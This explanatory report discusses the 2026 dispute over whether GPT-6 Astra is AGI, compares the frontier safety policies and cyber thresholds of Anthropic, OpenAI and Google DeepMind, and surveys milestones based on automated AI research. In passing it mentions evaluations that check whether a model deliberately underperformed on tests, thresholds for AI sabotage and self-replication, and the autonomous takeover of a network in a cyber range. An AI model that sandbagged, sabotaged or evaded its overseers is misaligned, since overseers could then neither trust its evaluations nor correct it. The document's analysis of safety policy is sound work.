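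Settling the question was difficult even with the oldest tests. The Society cited evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by originating something its designers can't account for. Astra's many benchmark results were mixed. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks has a threshold score for AGI.

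The Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI could build than of what Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were discussing, could do.

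The question was easiest to answer under the most generous definition, Agüera y Arcas's, which counts only breadth. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas reasons that mastering language opens the way to almost any other task. By that definition Astra was AGI, but so were the chatbots of 2023, so Astra was not a new milestone. On the Levels of AGI grid, Astra's level would depend on a list of tasks that nobody has drawn up.

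The standard of a "well-educated adult" did less to help settle the question than its precise wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues had not published a score for Astra, and whether Astra would improve on GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories depends partly on what counts as memory. They do not accept external aids, but Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system can learn and adapt, it is a detail whether it remembers through its weights or through notes on a scratchpad.

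Marcus answered Huang with a harder list of ten tasks, which he had proposed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete, and mentions tasks such as mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and notes that Marcus had helped develop the easier definition. The objection seems fair, because very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and a system could fail the list and still match such adults at everything they normally do.

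### Two scores on the same games

The benchmark people cited most was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the scoring compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

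*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports two headline scores for the model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that earlier work remains available.

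OpenAI had complained about the standard approach before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the July harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

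The headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does. With the standard harness, where Astra had to rebuild its understanding from notes, its score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, which let it keep its earlier reasoning, the score rose only from 98.0% to 98.6%.

Both scores measure something useful. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, including how well they decide what to write down. The adapter shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it. It also seems closer to the human test, since people keep their train of thought between moves. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*,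 advertised the 99.9% score.

Even a score of 62.7% is hard to call subhuman. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, though not necessarily efficiently. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public set. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI has an interest in the result and the estimate covers a different set of games, but it suggests that 100% is a demanding standard for human-level performance. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines.

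ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. A result from another harness supports this caution. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, from about 30% to 99.95%. A vendor's own run is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's, but if the result holds up, Astra is not the only model that can get a near-perfect score.

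### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and small changes to that wording matter. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) paraphrases it as doing *all* such work as well as people or better, which covers more work but only requires AI to match people.

The closest available test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. A table that Anthropic published with its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

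On this evidence, Astra fell well short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. It matched or beat the professional on about one project in five, but to meet the definition it would have to beat the professional on more than half. The index also leaves out in-person work, which a strict reading of the definition would include.

Astra's 21% score is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its table appeared two months after Brockman spoke. Freelance projects are only part of the economy, and the share of projects a system can do is not the share of economic value. A system might also do most of the work on a project and fail because of one bad component. But these problems would have to be very large to turn 21% into "most". In the same table, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, about twice Astra's score, so a system may soon reach a 50% milestone.

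Financial markets offer a less direct economic test. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that if investors expected AI to speed up growth greatly, real interest rates would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He told Roytburg that Astra had barely moved them. But interest rates reflect the economic effects investors expect from AI, which are closer to the idea of transformative AI than to AGI. A model could match an educated adult in every faculty but spread through firms too slowly to affect interest rates.

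### What a definition needs in order to settle a claim

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, steps back from the question of which definition is true and asks which could decide a public claim. The paper rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could run a test and agree on the outcome.
- **Generality:** the definition fixes a broad set of domains in advance, or requires success in unfamiliar conditions.
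- **Autonomy:** it is explicit about whether the system must act on its own, or whether answering prompts is enough.
- **Comparison:** it names the people or standard a system must match.
- **Stability:** nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results, and old results stay interpretable.

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rules.

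| Family of definitions | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a range of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's 2018 wording | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Well-educated adult, by Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
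| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusal to define AGI at all | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Aguilera Briones then applies the ratings to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. This argument combines a demanding comparison from one family of definitions with an easy test from another. It can succeed under the task-based definition if everyone accepts the choice of tasks, but it fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the system to match the adult across the whole profile and not just on many items. The paper relies on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, so its verdicts on particular systems are out of date. Its point about mixing two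 standards still applies to Astra.

The ratings are one person's judgement, as Aguilera Briones concedes, and two of them look generous. Aguilera Briones rates Hendrycks and colleagues "high" for their comparison with people, although they had no human sample. ARC-AGI also gets "high" for testability, yet Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, which ARC Prize's definition of AGI does not mention. A definition meant to settle claims should also specify the harness and a passing score.

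### Is the term empty?

The term "AGI" can be useful without an exact definition, though some people conclude from all this that it means nothing. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers them by comparing AGI to a region that someone is driving towards, whose exact borders matter only on arrival. A driver who leaves London for the Scottish Highlands knows to go north, and can pack for the weather, without knowing which village is the first one in the Highlands. Similarly, people could sensibly prepare for AGI in 2015 with only a rough idea of it.

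The comparison also answers the Huxiu essay's argument that the dispute would have disappeared if AI had really crossed the threshold, since people should be expected to disagree near a vague border. But this answer works best when the rival borders are close together, and here they are far apart. Agüera y Arcas put the border three years before Astra, while OpenAI's own was still some way ahead. That is a very wide range for a government deciding when a rule should take effect.

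Much of the September argument was about how to use words, so no further experiment could have ended it. These questions included whether breadth is enough, whether a scratchpad counts as memory, and whether an educated adult must be able to write a great screenplay. The choice of harness was similar, since both sides accepted both scores. Other questions were factual, such as how many paid projects Astra could finish to a professional standard and whether it could keep learning a job over several weeks. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That last claim is factual, though hard to test, but whether AGI needs such a spark is a matter of definition.

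Naming a test in advance would have separated the two kinds of question. Suppose OpenAI had announced in August that it would claim AGI when a model passed half the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Critics could have called the index too narrow or the pass mark too low, but on Anthropic's figures Astra would have fallen short of that mark.

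## How far do the developers' danger thresholds agree?

Most leading AI developers have published a frontier safety policy, a document listing capabilities that could lead to severe harm and the precautions the company will take when a model has them. The companies agree fairly well on which capabilities are worrying, but much less on how strong a capability must be before it calls for precautions, how to test for it, and what the company must then do.

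Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Many of the companies had promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on the policies.

### From a threat to a safeguard

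A safety policy has four main parts: a threat, a capability threshold, a test and a set of safeguards. Anthropic worries, for example, that someone with ordinary scientific training could use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the matching threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Testers gather evidence about whether a model has crossed this threshold. If it has, Anthropic applies safeguards, including automatic filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for vetted researchers, and tighter security around the model's weights.

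Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for new weapons, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, was past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

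Two companies can worry about the same threat and still set different thresholds, tests or safeguards for it. Comparing only the threats they list will therefore overstate how much they agree.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, two of which are the chemical and biological ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, in settings such as an AI company's own research, that the systems could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The last covers the automation of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this last threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

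The policy is best known for its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose role has shrunk with each rewrite. In 2023 an ASL described both a class of model and the protections it needed. From October 2024 the term covered only the protections. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It still uses the term for protections already in place. For example, its ASL-3 protections include the filters, access controls and security measures for known weapons.

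For future capabilities, a developer should now make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. For known weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This standard allows better safeguards that have not been invented yet. But it is easier to disagree about whether an argument is strong than about whether a company has installed a particular control.

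The 2026 rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits only to the plans. These differ little for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard, but they differ widely for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers in that area show that even users backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with their models. Its own plan is a set of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, along with an outside review of its published risk report.

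Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has therefore made some promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will match their standard or delay development until it can.

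GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That seems right, but this approach makes the thresholds less useful as shared milestones, because outsiders need to know what will happen when a model reaches one. They can now learn from Anthropic's research threshold what Anthropic would like the whole industry to do, but rather less about whether Anthropic itself will stop.

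### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two ratings, High and Critical. When OpenAI released the second version in April 2025, it said a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risk. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

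The 2025 version relaxed OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now release a high-risk model after taking appropriate precautions, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same year, points out another weakness, which is that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. This became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI had to apply the Critical rating.

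The developers agree most on which threats to list, but even their lists don't quite match. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products and how its models should behave. Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as one of its main categories of severe risk.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google DeepMind works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and then identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1, published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less severe risks at a lower level of capability. So far these exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment,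 but not for cyber attack.

Google DeepMind tries to notice when a model is approaching a CCL. Its testers run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, set low enough that no model should go from below it to the CCL between two rounds of testing. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber attack but not reached the CCL. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model still looks far from the CCL, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when the first threshold was set too low, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the threshold was moved for that reason or just because a model had crossed it.

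Tests can also understate a model's abilities if it doesn't try. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised its chemical and biological evaluations as tests and deliberately underperformed.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ on where safeguards apply. When a Google model reaches a CCL for misuse, which includes cyber attack, the company requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only for use outside the company. It can still use and develop the model internally without them, although it expects adequate security for the weights. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. The same model could therefore face more restrictions inside OpenAI than inside Google DeepMind.

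The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the new lower levels but criticises the framework for still depending on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### Three thresholds for cyber attack

Cyber attack is a good domain for comparing the policies because the companies describe the danger in similar words. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collected its member companies' thresholds in February. The table uses the paper's wording for OpenAI and Google, though the Google wording predates version 3.1.

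| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No cyber threshold in the current scaling policy. The previous policy described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | High: removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, real critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | Cyber uplift level 1: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
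| Baseline for comparison | None stated; "enhance" implies attackers without the model | High: the obstacles attackers face now. Critical: none, since the model must succeed alone | The harm people would expect without the model. Decisions about release also take account of rival public models |
| Test | Evaluations under a separate compliance framework | Internal evaluations and expert assessment | Early warning evaluations, with an alert threshold below the CCL |
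| Consequence | None set in the scaling policy | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, security for the weights, and safeguards before outside release |

The Frontier Model Forum lists the older wording in Anthropic's column as a threshold, but Anthropic's 2025 policy treated it as a capability that needed more investigation and required no safeguards for it. Anthropic now covers cyber attacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet a new California law.

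Anthropic has taken cyber precautions even though its scaling policy has no cyber threshold. In June 2026 it released one new model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked it from cyber and biological tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay. These steps went further than some written thresholds would have required, but readers of the scaling policy could not have predicted them and competitors could not have planned to match them.

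The differences in baseline are less visible and may matter more. For example, beginners might complete 10% of a security exercise with the AI models of 2023, 40% with the best model now available to the public, and 45% with a new model. The new model is a very large help compared with the 2023 models, but it adds only five points to what the public can already do, which a developer could reasonably call insignificant. If every developer measures against the best model already available, a long series of small steps can produce a dangerous capability without any company ever reporting a significant increase.

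The companies use both fixed and moving baselines. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help beyond what other public research and tools provide, so its baseline moves as those improve. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, its own release probably adds little risk. This comparison is a fair way to judge what one release adds but a poor way to decide whether the capability is dangerous, so a shared milestone would need a fixed baseline.

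### Where GPT-6 Astra falls

In August 2026 OpenAI had to use its top rating, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra has them, but a cautious developer should act on it, since the tests may have missed something. A Critical rating allows release once the company has satisfied itself that its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the announcement.

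Outside evidence came later, on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network. They succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

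The result fits well with the half of OpenAI's wording about novel attacks on hardened targets, because the models did original security research along the way. It is weaker evidence on the other half, which concerns many real critical systems. The conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company under attack would usually have people watching the network, and this test did not measure how much difference they would make.

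Applying other companies' wording to the same result shows how far the thresholds agree. None of these companies has rated Astra, so the placements below are only interpretations of their published wording.

- **Meta:** Its first cyber threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection. This is close to a description of the test, and Astra has probably reached it.
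- **Anthropic's older wording:** Astra can apparently automate sophisticated attacks. The wording also mentions intrusions that are hard to detect, which a test without defenders can't show.
- **Amazon:** The threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled person. No such person took part, although a model that can do the whole job would presumably help one.
- **Google DeepMind:** The threshold depends on expected harm in the world, so the result would have to go into a further estimate of who might use the model, against whom, and with what success.

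Astra would probably be at or near all four thresholds, so the companies' wordings give roughly the same result. They agree partly because Astra is so strong that small differences in wording hardly matter. A weaker model that helped a beginner with half of an attack would be much harder to classify, and the companies would be more likely to disagree.

### What the policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts how many of 12 companies' policies include each element, using versions that predate the 2026 rewrites. All 12 include some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine cover how often the company will evaluate its models, and eight describe conditions for halting development. Only seven address elicitation; the exceptions are Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

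This gap matters because differences in elicitation could lead two companies with identical thresholds to give the same model different ratings. Even a company that takes elicitation seriously can fall short. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. It thought the effect on safety was small.

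METR's counts show that the policies have a similar structure, but their content may differ. A company gets the same mark whether its conditions for halting development are strict or vague.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' thresholds for cyber attack are mostly variations on two: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of previously unknown software flaws as a major step. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus, and the table of members' thresholds supports that description, though an industry body has some interest in finding a consensus.

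But the Forum acknowledges that companies have no agreed definition of the "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help they write that a model must provide. Several companies also refer to targets with "hardened" or "best practice" security, with little agreement about what that includes. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a security exercise without a model and 20% complete it with one. The model has doubled their success rate, but 80% still fail. One company could call this help significant and another could wait until half of the beginners succeed, and both would be following their policies.

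The thresholds also focus heavily on unskilled attackers. Microsoft is an exception, because its Critical rating includes a model that enables expert, well-resourced attackers to use new strategies against hardened targets. The Forum notes that most other frameworks barely cover such attackers, who may gain less from a model but can do the greatest damage. It also asks whether to worry about one attacker who becomes very dangerous or about thousands who each become slightly more dangerous. This question is unsettled, and a company that tests for the first risk could miss the second entirely.

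### Proposals for a common standard

The Forum makes the most modest proposal, which is to agree on what "significant" help and "state of the art" security mean. Companies could do this without changing their policies, and it would remove much of the ambiguity in the example above.

Common risk tiers are more ambitious. A risk tier is a band of risk, whereas the companies mostly rate capability. The University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin work on a standard set. *Risk Tiers* (2025) presents the results and acknowledges that a complete standard would need further work.

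To take an invented example, one tier might cover any model that adds more than a 1% chance per year of a cyber attack costing over $10 billion. OpenAI could keep its High and Critical ratings and Google DeepMind its CCLs, if each company said which tier a model at each level would belong to. Disagreements about wording would then become disagreements about a number, which people can at least investigate. The tiers would also account for safeguards, so a capable model behind good filters could be in a lower tier than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify.

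The weakness of risk tiers is that someone has to estimate the risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold already refers to expected harm on a severe scale but gives no figure. Two competent teams could easily differ by a factor of ten on the chance of a rare attack, which is enough to move a model into a different tier. Tiers therefore seem more useful for deciding how cautious a capability threshold should be than for rating a model directly. Koessler and colleagues recommended the same approach for risk estimates in general.

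Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, proposed a third approach. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix break a dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model acquires on the way to it. They group these into zones by how close each is to a final red line. For cyber attacks, the zones might run from solving short security exercises, through carrying out linked steps in a weakly protected network, to taking over a well-protected one.

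A developer must disclose more with each zone. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report a precursory capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests reveal it, before they release the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would exchange it with institutes in other countries. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose within one company, while the Apollo proposal would give the early warning to people outside the developer.

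Recent progress supports the idea of an early warning but also shows how little time it might give. A model first compromised the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and the institute reported on 1 December that its hardest one had been compromised too. A government that heard about the first result would have had less than eight months to prepare for the second. The approach also assumes that models acquire abilities in roughly the expected order. If a model skips a zone, perhaps because a new training method improves several skills at once, the warning comes late or not at all.

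### The case for separate thresholds

A reasonable argument for letting each company set its own thresholds is that the early ones were often wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company concluded that the original level of ability did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. It also dropped a fixed rule for the margin between a tested model and a threshold, since evaluators could not yet predict what margin they needed. In 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons once and its threshold for automated research twice. A single company can make such corrections in weeks, but if 12 companies and several governments had adopted the first version together, they might still be using it.

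Separate lists also cover different dangers. Meta has a cyber threshold for large-scale fraud and scams, which the others' cyber thresholds don't mention, and Google DeepMind has kept manipulation on its list after OpenAI moved it elsewhere. An early common list could well have left out both. Companies also release their models in different ways. Filters can protect a model that people reach through a company's servers, but they do little for one whose weights anybody can download and alter. This is a good reason for different safeguards but a weaker one for different thresholds, since the underlying capability is the same.

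Anthropic has praised California's law for preserving developers' flexibility in how they implement safety measures, but it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate.

The history of corrections is a strong reason not to freeze the tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to keep vague wording or baselines that change whenever a rival releases a model. A company could keep its own threshold for action, revise it whenever the evidence changed, and still report how much a model helps a beginner compared with the tools available in a fixed year. Outsiders could then see whether two companies had found different capabilities or had just set different thresholds.

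## Can milestones be defined by how much AI research is automated?

Researchers can define milestones by the share of AI research that AI systems do, or by how much those systems speed it up. Many people prefer these measures to a general capability scale because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other capability arrive sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. A company progressing that fast might pass its thresholds for cyber attack and biological weapons before it had safeguards ready for either.

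The yardstick also avoids some of the arguments about AGI, since an AI system that can't write a good screenplay still counts if it can do the research. But some of the main proposals measure speed, others measure which jobs AI can do, and one measures how many decisions people leave to it.

### Greenblatt's levels

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a scale based on how much AI speeds up research labour. A threefold speed-up means that AI helps a company build more powerful AI as much as having its employees work three times faster would. The baseline is employees with only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt assumes that the company can spend as much on running AI assistants as it does on salaries, and that it has time to adapt, perhaps six months.

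He names four levels:

- **3x AIs** seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, but are much faster, more knowledgeable and more persistent.
- **10x AIs** seem about as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company, with the same advantages.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI)** beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work that a person could do remotely. It is also at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much.
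- **Very generally superhuman AIs** are far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The top two levels have no multiplier, because speeding up human employees is a less helpful comparison once their work is obsolete.

One advantage of measuring only labour is that it leaves out how much computing power a company owns, which people often disagree about and which isn't a property of the model. But it is harder to say what counts as labour. One reader pointed out that developers already use AI models to generate training data and grade answers, and that current training methods might not work without them. On the original definition, an old model such as GPT-4.1 might then have more than doubled research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader then objected that the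 narrower definition would underrate an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerated sharply anyway.

### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster research

A labour multiplier is different from a multiplier for software progress (better algorithms and training methods) or for AI progress overall, and their values can differ widely.

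Suppose a researcher's typical project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on choosing experiments, interpreting results and reviewing work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the project takes 64, so the researcher works about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only about 1.67 times as fast. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

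Research also needs computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. If labour increases 1.56 times and computing power stays the same, software progress becomes 1.56^0.55, or about 1.28, times as fast.

Finally, AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power, which faster coding does not provide. Greenblatt roughly estimates that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress. Coding ten times faster therefore makes overall AI progress about 11% faster (0.4 × 1.28 + 0.6 ≈ 1.11).

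The real effect could be larger, since AI may also speed up the other 60 hours and researchers may switch to projects that need a lot of code. But the calculation shows how a researcher can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up in coding while the company's models improve at nearly the old rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster researchers must work, the labour multiplier. Software progress would have to speed up perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and computing power matter about equally, the labour multiplier is roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. For a company several months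 into a doubling, Cotra guesses a multiplier of about 10, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

Greenblatt's original conversion gives a lower answer. He estimated that 3x AIs would speed up overall progress about 1.6 times and 10x AIs about 3.2 times, so a doubling of overall speed would fall between the 3x and 10x levels. Two people who agree on how fast a company's models are improving can therefore disagree by a factor of two about which of his levels it has reached.

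### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario defines its stages by the jobs AI can do.

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and cheaply enough that the company can run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

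The group estimated that these stages would speed up algorithmic progress by about 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times. These multipliers are guesses about each stage's effects, so they could be badly wrong even if the stages arrived in order. In the example above, instant coding alone would speed up progress by far less than five times. To reach that figure, a superhuman coder would also have to help with much of the other work, or make up for scarce computing power with better-designed experiments.

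Greenblatt later wished he had included full automation of AI research as a level. He thought it probably came below TEDAI, because an AI might do all the research while still having weaknesses that the research didn't expose, such as in vision.

### Five levels of control

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, how to adapt after deployment. At Level 5, AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

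The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5. The count classifies research papers, and the field has still not shown sustained gains across successive generations of models, so the 5.9% does not show that Level 5 has arrived in any important sense. A small system that rewrites its own learning method in an experiment could qualify for Level 5, while an assistant that triples the speed of a whole company might be at Level 1.

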